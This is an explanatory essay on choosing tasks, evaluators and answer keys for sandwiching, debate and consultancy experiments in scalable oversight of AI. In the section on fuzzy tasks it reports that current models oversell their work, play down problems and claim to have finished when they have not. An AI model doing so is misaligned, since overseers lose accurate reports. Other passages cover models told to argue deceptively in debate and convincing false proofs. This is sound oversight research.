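# Choosing tasks and evaluators for experiments on overseeing superhuman AI

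## What a sandwiching experiment is and what it stands in for

A sandwiching experiment tests methods for overseeing artificial intelligence. Researchers pick a task that an AI model can do better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. They ask ordinary people to get correct work out of the model, then score the result against answers from the specialists or another trustworthy source. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. The ordinary people stand in for future human experts, who will have to oversee AI systems stronger than any of them.

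Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging or training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. The term's meaning has shifted, as two definitions cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. By 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for the problem of supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...". Sandwiching addresses this second problem, which is a shortage of human ability rather than human time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, so the evidence for and against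 these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

### Why nobody can run the real test

Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works when the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so their ratings would reward code that merely looks right.

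Measuring how often an oversight method leads people to the right verdict requires someone who knows the right verdict. If the best human experts are the ones using the method with such an assistant, nobody is left to check their work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that if researchers had an independent source of truth for such questions, they would simply train models on it, but without one they cannot measure whether the method worked. The paper proposes starting in areas where the experimenter knows the answer and the evaluator does not.

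This assumes that there is a truth to find. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explicitly assumes that a model's output has some quality that people could in theory learn, for instance through its consequences, even if no rater can see it at the time.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. She started from the example of getting health advice from GPT-3, a language model of the time. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of medical text and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but with ordinary prompting it tended to imitate a random internet user. The problem was how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had it.

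Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks with no simple rule or program that scores the answer. The game of Go, for example, was no use to her. The program AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human, and probably makes moves that top players could not even recognise as good, but the rules of the game decide who won and so provide all the training signal anyone needs. Human judgement never has to stretch. Her three examples of sandwiching were these:

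- Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles themselves, then try to match that performance.
- Specialists in a field such as economics or physics train a model to answer long-form questions. People who know very little about the field try to do as well.
- People fluent in both English and French train a model to translate. People fluent in only one of the languages, perhaps with nothing but a dictionary for the other, try to do as well.

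The less capable group may use almost any help, such as AI assistants that explain technical terms or fetch papers, dividing the problem among many people, or training in how to judge. It may not use the specialists' expertise, even indirectly through tools the specialists helped build. Cotra expected that a method that worked under this rule in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, would have a good chance of still working once models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This hope depends on both conditions, which a single successful experiment does not meet.

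### Three roles and two loops

The proposal was still untested when Bowman and colleagues turned it into a protocol. They call a model *capable* of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. A model that is capable in this sense but does badly when someone simply asks it to do the task is *misaligned*. The protocol measures how much of that lost performance people can recover, and it has three parties:

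- The **experts** have all the skill and knowledge they need to oversee the task, and they do so in good faith. They appear only at the end, to evaluate.
- The **model** has most or all of the skill and knowledge too, but does not reliably apply it.
- The **non-experts** understand the task and want it done well, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill, so that unaided they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model doing it.

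The experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, adjusting their approach as they go, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts examine the model only after that, and compare it with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method based on the experts' assessment and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such methods fail.

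The experiment therefore tests the non-experts' confidence as well as their accuracy. A method succeeds when the non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt without any input from the experts, because no such input will be available in the target setting, the future case in which human experts oversee AI stronger than any of them.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues then ran a much simpler experiment to see whether suitable tasks existed. They relaxed the protocol in two ways. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer key to a published test replaced live experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic, weak by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are now of historical interest.

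One task came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at levels from high school to professional. Participants were limited here by lack of knowledge, since few people know both property law and the sociology of Max Weber, and those working unaided could not search the web. The other task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed participants only five minutes.

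Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. In each group one person, working without help, scored far higher than the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and higher than the model. The researchers suspected a gift for trivia in one case and for speed-reading in the other, but could not fully rule out cheating, and dropped both people from the results. The remaining four in each group answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

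| Percentage of questions correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simply asked | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, confidence-weighted vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone, beating the model's best score by about ten points. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept, but warned that participants sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

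The expert scores in the bottom row of the table are less reliable than they look, because the study didn't test any experts. The MMLU figure is the benchmark makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from readers without a time limit. The QuALITY "expert" is therefore the same sort of person as the non-expert, but can spend half an hour reading. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that overseers of a superhuman system won't have.

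On MMLU, people alone and the model alone scored exactly the same, which looks less like a weak evaluator overseeing a strong model than like two equals with different knowledge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the transcripts and found that participants who got an MMLU question right had held shorter conversations with the model than those who got it wrong (4.5 turns on average against 5.6, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a replication). They suggest that participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and gone with the model on the rest. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions would produce long conversations anyway.

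A rough calculation estimates the accuracy the rule could produce. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Accuracy without help is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so the observed 57.2% gives *k* ≈ 0.43. If the participant takes the model's answer on everything else, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too, accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the measured 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, since people misjudge what they know and questions that are hard for people are often hard for models, so such a close match is partly luck. Still, the MMLU result was possible even if no participant was good at judging the model. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72% against a measured 76.8%. The conversation itself might explain the small difference, though on that task Recchia and colleagues found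 no link between a conversation's length and its accuracy.

They also ran a new experiment with 192 people on two-option questions from law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which were meant to be hard without specialist knowledge. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants started at about 55% and reached 71% after talking to the model, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They fell short of the model even though their instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to help in 2022.

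### Debate and consultancy

Plain chat is the simplest form of oversight, and many later experiments compare two more structured forms. In **debate**, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and an evaluator picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted the winner to be the system that gives the human judge the most true and useful information.

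In **consultancy**, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the evaluator can question it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that an evaluator who always agrees scores no better than chance.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy closely resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, though a chatbot is usually right more than half the time.

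### The analogy, and two choices it leaves open

Sandwiching experiments rest on an analogy between non-experts trying to match experts' answers now and experts trying to find the truth later. If non-experts using some method reach the experts' answers, then experts using the same method should reach answers that no human yet has. Testing whether the analogy holds requires separate experiments. Even if it holds, it doesn't determine which task to use or how weak the evaluator should be.

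Non-expert evaluators vary widely in ability. Bowman's participants scored 57% on MMLU unaided. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) cites an earlier measurement in which workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk scored 35% on similar questions. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, people without specialist knowledge got 51% right when given GPT-3.5's explanations, and the model alone got 52%. These people knew too little to improve on the model's answers. An experimenter who recruited only people like them in 2022 would have concluded that people with a model's help do no better than the model alone, while one who recruited well-read generalists would have concluded that they do better.

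What evaluators already know can also affect the results of debate experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Human evaluators' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the evaluators. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Those two models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few mistakes and had many chances to introduce new ones. People and models may well differ as evaluators in deeper ways, but this comparison can't separate those differences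 from the effect of starting knowledge, because the humans who saw debates started below 50% and the models started at about 85%.

The choice of task can also make a method look better than it is. Irving and Askell point out that if the truth is obvious, or no plausible false story exists, the honest side wins a debate however poor the judge is. Giving the evaluator nothing to check has the opposite effect. Their example is a debate over a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. No method could do better than chance on this task, so even a good one would look worthless.

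A more recent case shows how much the choice of task and evaluator can change what an experiment measures. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use the sandwich design to test whether non-experts can steer a model towards a professional specification for a website. Their method breaks the job into small multiple-choice questions. With one model, it raised the share of requirements met to 55%, from 36% with free-form conversation. In the main runs, however, another AI model played the non-expert and was given the finished specification as its "intent", and a third model scored the results in place of an expert. The researchers checked the simulated users against real ones, and the gain may well be real. But the simulated non-expert only had to communicate a specification it already had, and people overseeing superhuman AI won't have one.

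## What makes a task suitable

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine requirements for tasks used in debate experiments. No language model could hold a debate in 2019, so they planned to have people play the debaters as well as the judge. Most of the requirements apply to any experiment in which a weaker evaluator oversees a stronger party.

1. The experimenters know the true answer from some source other than the debate. Without one they can't tell success from failure.
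2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one at the start. Otherwise an honest victory is no evidence of good judging.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, the experimenters could simply ask the judge the question directly.
4. A complete proof is too long to fit into the debate. A debater who can write out the whole proof has no need to answer the opponent, so the task wouldn't test the exchange between them.
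5. The judge can check some facts, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. A judge with nothing to check is guessing.
6. Liars have no "tells". Tone of voice, eye contact or a pause to invent something can betray a human liar but wouldn't betray an AI, so honest victories won this way may not carry over.
7. Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful enough for statistically significant results. The numbers needed grow quickly, because researchers will want to compare many versions of the debate rules and many ways of improving the judging.
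8. The task involves a known bias, such as racial prejudice. This one is optional. It lets experimenters see whether debate helps judges set the bias aside or makes it worse.
9. Ideally, the task is realistic. A method that works on puzzles may fail on the scientific or ethical questions that people will actually put to AI.

### Two trials

Irving and Askell describe two informal trials that meet different requirements on the list. In the single-pixel debate, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog. One truthfully argues for the animal it shows, and the other lies. The judge can't see the photograph, only the rectangles the debaters draw to illustrate their claims. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel, which is the only move that can't be a lie.

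Claims about a large area of an image imply claims about smaller areas within it, so an honest debater can narrow a disagreement until a single pixel settles it. In one example, two debaters disagree about whether an image shows a dog or a cat. The liar points to the dog's floppy ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that a cat's head would then have to fill a spot where there is only brick. The liar says the animal is behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge inside a certain small rectangle, and the liar resigns because the rectangle is all one colour.

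The honest side usually won. The task meets most of the requirements, and the supply of photographs is endless, but it is unrealistic and has no obvious connection to any bias. It also has a serious problem with tells. A judge could ask each debater to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, which is easy when describing a real photograph and hard when inventing one. Irving and Askell therefore didn't trust the honest victories enough to run a full experiment without more careful design.

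In their other trial, two experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson. One debate asked whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. Roughly, P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and BPP contains those it can solve equally fast if it may flip coins and occasionally make a mistake. To reduce cues about who was lying, the debaters wrote out the transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, planning to show the finished text to other judges. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the layperson was thinking.

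In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output true. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and anything else they said could be a lie. The liar described a supposedly fast algorithm. The honest debater quoted the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and argued that one step of the algorithm broke it. This time the judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater.

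Irving and Askell offer this single debate as an illustration, not as data. The question also had no proven answer, so the "truth" was the belief that both experts happened to share. Still, the failed debate suggests a requirement missing from the nine, which is that the evaluator must understand the question. Bowman and colleagues later built this into their definition of a non-expert. One possible objection is that a good oversight method should expose misunderstandings by itself, and the remedy here did change the method, by letting the judge ask questions. But those questions also give the liar more chances to slip, which the written transcript was meant to prevent.

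### Requirements that conflict

The better established an answer is, the harder it is to argue convincingly against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had this difficulty in *FindTheFlaws* when they prepared pairs of correct and flawed solutions to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They asked specialists, most of them with PhDs, for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. The specialists accepted only 33 of the flawed solutions a model had drafted and reworked the other 165. In 19 cases the team changed the answer choices, most often because the specialists couldn't argue adequately for any of the wrong answers offered.

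With harder questions, the risk is instead that the answer key is wrong. The same team assembled 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong according to the key. For 97 of the questions, neither of the two clinicians who tried them gave the key's answer. The questions may have been too hard for both, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians may have followed different standards from the American exam. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong makes errors in the key more likely, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

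Writing new questions doesn't remove the problem. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) warns that making questions longer or more complex often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty. Good questions at the limit of human expertise also take experts a long time to write. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to produce the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a test for AI models.

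In their 2026 debate study, Carro and colleagues constructed both the true and the false answers. They chose ten little-known developments in science and technology, with ten subtopics each. Each item paired a true and a false view of the topic with a true and a false statement about the subtopic. The false statement is plausible because it fits the false view. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed, for instance, will readily accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers also arranged for about half of the evaluators to start with the wrong view, so that they could measure both corrections and new mistakes.

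The researchers still had trouble getting the AI debaters to disagree properly. Developers train these models to be truthful, so two of them might reword their positions until both meant the same thing. The researchers had to instruct each debater to keep to its assigned view of the whole topic. Irving and Askell had worried about a similar problem with human debaters, since experts who know a subject well enough to debate it may have little practice at lying about it. Poor lying biases the result toward the honest side, which can then win against opponents much weaker than a model trained to persuade.

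Realism conflicts with nearly every other requirement on the list. Realistic questions need expensive experts, are scarce and often have disputed answers, especially when they involve ethical bias. Irving and Askell suggest starting with synthetic tasks and working up to realistic ones, with different experiments covering different requirements. They acknowledge that this takes longer and could miss problems that appear only when several requirements interact.

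There is some evidence that tidy tasks can make a method look better than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting truthful answers out of a model without human labels for the task itself. They argue that the usual test sets have three convenient properties: no feature of the text stands out more than its truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every item has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem. In another, the method had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on a set in which 99% or all of the commands were harmless. A third mixed maths solutions with political opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three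 challenges.

The models were small and no human evaluators took part, so the size of the effect may not transfer. But many debate experiments use a similar simplification, in which the evaluator knows that exactly one of two answers is right. An overseer of real work wouldn't know that.

### Headroom

A follow-up to Cotra's proposal, also from 2021, gives a shorter list of what a sandwiching project needs. Two of its four items, a trustworthy measure of success and a model able to outperform the people supervising it, restate requirements from 2019. Another is a natural plan of attack, a reasonably simple method that the researchers expect to work. The most useful addition is headroom, which requires that simple baseline methods fall well short of the best possible performance, mainly because the training signal is wrong and not because the model is incapable.

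The proposal scores an example task against its own list. In the task, a model answers questions about a document almost as long as the model can process, while each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

| Criterion | Score out of 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy measure | 5 | People who read the whole document can decide whether an answer is right |
| Model better than its supervisors | 3 | The advantage comes from an artificial limit, and questions that draw on several passages may be too hard for the model |
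| Headroom | 2 | An ordinary question-answering model might already do nearly as well, and a larger one would do better still |
| Plan of attack | 4 | One model can pick out passages while another judges whether they support an answer |

The task is weakest on headroom, which matters more for learning about oversight than its strongest point, the measure of success. A measure of success is easy to arrange when the only handicap is hidden text.

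Headroom is the performance a model loses to poor supervision. Let *B* be the model's score when non-experts supervise it in the simplest way, and *C* its score when experts supervise it. The estimated headroom is *C* − *B*. No oversight method can recover the remaining 100 − *C*, which is beyond the model's ability. If *B* is 60% and *C* is 90%, a good method can recover up to 30 points. If *C* is 62%, even a perfect method gains only two points and will look useless. Zhou and colleagues also describe an oversight method's effect in terms of the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve.

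The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues did not measure *C*, how well the model does under expert supervision. Its expert scores estimate how well people do on the questions, so it's unclear how much more a better method could have improved the model's performance. Measuring *C* properly may require training a model on the experts' judgements, which can be expensive.

An easier check is to try a larger model. If it closes most of the gap under the same simple supervision, the smaller one mainly lacked ability. Headroom is weak if larger models improve under simple supervision but better supervision would still help a lot at any given size. It is strong if larger models do no better, or level off far below what is possible. The 2021 proposal accepts the weak form but prefers the strong one because it is a better analogy to superhuman AI.

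AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for datasets of problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that could arise when AI does research and development. These problems should also show "flat or inverse scaling", meaning that larger models do no better on them, or do worse. AISI also asks for a benchmark of research advice, with evidence that scores on it are uncorrelated with the general progress that comes from more computing power and from training on tasks a program can check. If scores rise with every new model anyway, an experimenter can't easily tell whether a gain came from better oversight or greater ability.

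Flat scaling alone doesn't make a task suitable. Models of every size will score 50% on a hidden coin flip, and a badly worded question or a wrong answer key can produce the same flat line. A convincing case also needs a second measurement showing that larger models improve when experts supervise them, which indicates that the problem is the supervision rather than the question.

Most debate and consultancy experiments avoid the issue by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer, so the model fails to give the right answer by design, whatever its ability. These experiments test whether evaluators can detect deception, but not whether better supervision draws out a model's unused ability.

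### The dispute over fuzzy tasks

By Cotra's rule of thumb, a task is probably not fuzzy enough if a model can become superhuman at it without any human feedback or demonstrations. Go, which Cotra left out, has no headroom because its rules already supply all the training signal a model needs.

Experience with recent models lends this some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on larger or harder tasks, on work other than straightforward software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the result. The essay *benchmarking real work* argues that easily scored tasks also make good training material, so benchmarks built from them overestimate what models can do. Its evidence is anecdotal,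 but the mechanism is plausible. An experimenter who uses only easily checked tasks may be studying models on the tasks where they behave best.

The case for checkable tasks is mostly practical. A program can score thousands of answers quickly and consistently, while fuzzy tasks need experts, who take time and disagree with each other. Irving and Askell wanted to begin with simple, verifiable questions because the experimenters would know the answers. The 2021 criteria also put less weight on fuzziness than Cotra did.

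*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard to supervise. Judging whether a picture contains a bus is easy to supervise because anybody can tell, even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and these are the tasks that matter for overseeing advanced AI. They include much of science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence for it.

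So fuzziness alone is a poor reason to choose a task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of substitute task that are hard to supervise but have known answers. One is work that specialists can judge easily but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research completed after the model's training cutoff, so the results are known but the model hasn't seen them.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from mixing up two purposes. Cotra's objection that a task is no use if its score has already trained the model holds for a study of whether supervision can draw out a model's full ability. A study of whether people can judge a stronger adviser needs a reliable score, which a program can supply as long as the evaluator can't see the score.

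### Four candidate tasks

The scores below compare possible tasks against the two lists and the need for an evaluator who understands the question. They are rough judgements, where 0 means a task fails a requirement, 1 means it partly meets it, and 2 means it meets it. "Code review" here means deciding whether a piece of code works and is good enough to accept.

| Requirement | Graduate science questions | Chess | Medical advice | Code review |
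|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known true answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plausible false answers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No short proof | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Checkable facts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluator understands the question | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Enough data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Realism | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Headroom | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The table omits requirements that don't separate the candidates. In all four tasks, the model can know more than suitably chosen evaluators. Written AI arguments lack the human tells, simple methods such as debate are available for each task, and testing a known bias is optional. Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because a task with no answer key is useless whatever its other strengths, while realism matters more for some experiments than for others.

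**Graduate science questions** have a good answer key. Recchia and colleagues kept 191 of their 198 GPQA questions after checking them. But the supply is small, and a non-expert may misread a question as badly as the layperson misread the one about P and BPP. Headroom is poor because multiple-choice questions are easy to score and train on. By March 2025, leading models had already reached or passed the team's conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets. These questions suit comparing debate with consultancy, where one side must lie. The first error in each flawed solution is marked, so researchers can also check whether an evaluator rejected a solution for the right reason.

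**Chess** fails on realism and headroom, for the same reasons as Go. But chess programs play better than any human, so they can serve as the adviser and provide the correct answers. Chess is therefore the only one of the four where even the best human experts could be the weaker evaluators. In a small trial, *Deception Chess*, a human player took advice from three people, one honest and two deceptive, while playing against a computer. The organisers struggled to find participants. AI advisers would ease this problem, but a language model would have to put the program's moves into words. Chess would suit a test of whether strong players recognise bad advice better than weak ones do, but it would reveal little about how to train a model.

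**Medical advice** is realistic, and its false answers are very convincing. Even on the 222 exam questions where at least one clinician agreed with the key, a single clinician recognised only 44% of the model's flawed answers as flawed. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give many wrong answers, so medicine scores well on headroom. Its weakness is the answer key. Two medical reviewers checked model-written arguments about surgery, and for a fifth of the sentences they disagreed about whether there was a problem. Researchers can discard disputed questions, but this removed almost a third of the exam set, probably including some of the fuzziest cases. Medical advice suits a study of headroom that can pay for several clinicians per question. The clinicians in this project reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

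**Code review** is partly checkable and partly fuzzy. In the same project, individual programmers judged correctly whether a short program worked 98% of the time, and test cases could confirm the verdict. Explanations were harder to judge. Programmers found faults in half of the arguments that reached the correct verdict. When two programmers described what was wrong with a faulty argument, their accounts matched in about 60% of cases, but in only 26% when the argument had reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code is fuzzier still. Code review therefore suits a series of experiments with the same model and evaluators. Researchers could start with tests hidden from the evaluator, then move on to explanations and finally to the maintainers' decisions, to see at which point an oversight method stops working.

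## Where the correct answers come from

The most common answer key is agreement among experts, which can take a lot of work to establish. One example is GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions that Recchia and colleagues built on. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, paid people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry to write questions with four options each. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled non-experts, specialists in other fields, then tried it with full access to the web, spending more than half an hour on average.

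On GPQA's full set of 546 questions, the experts who checked them chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Non-experts scored 34% even with web search, while guessing gives 25%. This gap between experts and non-experts made GPQA attractive for sandwiching. But the 65% agreement also means that some answers in the key may be wrong, since either the expert or the writer could be mistaken when they disagree.

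Researchers therefore mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the checking experts generally got right and most non-experts got wrong. This subset has a better answer key, but it exaggerates the skill gap between experts and non-experts because the selection favours questions that non-experts happened to guess wrong.

When GPQA came out, the best model scored 39% on it. Less than a year later, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and its model o1 beat them. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting more than 90% for GPT-5.2. That leaves little room to measure further improvement, since Recchia and colleagues judged about 4% of the Diamond questions unreliable.

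Replacing such a key is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that *GPQA* cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics. It estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

### Experts are losing their lead

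Experts can supply the correct answers only while they know more than the model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on the original chart, and that METR has added tasks that would take people far longer.

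METR has no successful human attempt for some tasks, so it estimates how long a person would need. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend over time was much less sensitive to such an error. Even so, anyone planning a sandwiching experiment at this level would have trouble saying whether the experts were better than the model, and by how much.

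*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts design machine-learning experiments. In each of eight tasks, a model or an expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single graphics chip. The final score was based on test data that the experiment's designer never saw. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to read up on the field first. The comparison used only the best expert attempt at each task.

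Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that best attempt, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mostly because results varied widely between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that were quick to score. When they hid the scoring rule in four of them, an earlier model's efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

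The experts still had one advantage, because the strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, the model whose transcripts the researchers compared with the experts', rarely repeated an experiment.

Other comparisons suggest where experts are still ahead of models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed faster progress were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work,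 but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Experts therefore seem to keep their lead longer on tasks where their opinion is the only source of correct answers than on tasks that can be scored without it.

Once a model has caught up with the experts, using their answer key distorts the results. If the key is right on 90% of questions, a model that is always right scores 90%, and an evaluator who correctly sides with the model against the key is marked wrong each time. An oversight method that encouraged people to repeat the experts' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

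### Keys that don't need a stronger expert

The easiest substitute is to withhold evidence from the evaluator. With QuALITY, people who have the whole story can write the answer key, however capable the model becomes. Researchers can use that key to test whether the evaluator worked out what the story contains from the model's claims and quotations, but not whether a method makes up for missing skill, because the evaluator could easily answer the question with the text.

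Another kind of answer key marks the errors inside a solution. In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues combined mistakes models made on their own with mistakes specialists or models planted. The collection has 382 usable solutions to GPQA questions, 190 solutions to questions that apply theorems, and 1,266 arguments about whether short programs work. Specialists also labelled about 4,000 individual sentences on law, surgery and Lojban.

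An answer key with annotated errors shows whether an evaluator rejected a solution for the right reason, and it can also help explain why a method stops working. If debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, judges may be losing track of honest arguments, or debaters on both sides may be turning to misleading ones because the truth no longer gives them much of an advantage. Annotated errors let researchers check whether the debaters are pointing to real flaws.

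When experts annotate a model's natural mistakes, the answer key contains only the mistakes they noticed. Mistakes that fooled them count as correct reasoning, although these are the most relevant to superhuman AI. Planting errors avoids this, since whoever planted an error knows where it is even if no reviewer could find it. But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, and the original solution must be correct. Someone also has to decide whether the error an evaluator describes is the one in the answer key. Recchia and colleagues used another AI model to decide this, and that model can also make mistakes.

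**Machine-checked proofs** can remain reliable above human level. The author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can check that each step follows from the ones before. Researchers could show mathematicians ordinary versions of the proofs, hide the program's results on the formal versions, and count how often the mathematicians accept a bad proof. Current models already produce bad proofs that could be used, since Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among these models' errors.

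The program certifies only the formal statement, so someone must check that the statement means the same as the original question. A failed attempt to formalise a written proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, since the missing step may be easy to supply. To be sure that a proof is wrong, the experimenter needs a planted error or a counterexample. Most questions that people will ask AI, such as whether an experiment was worth running, have no formal statement.

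**Outcomes known later** can provide the correct answers to some of these questions. In a forecasting experiment, evaluators read a model's arguments about a future event and estimate its probability, and the researchers wait to see what happens. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, so the evaluators can be the best forecasters in the world.

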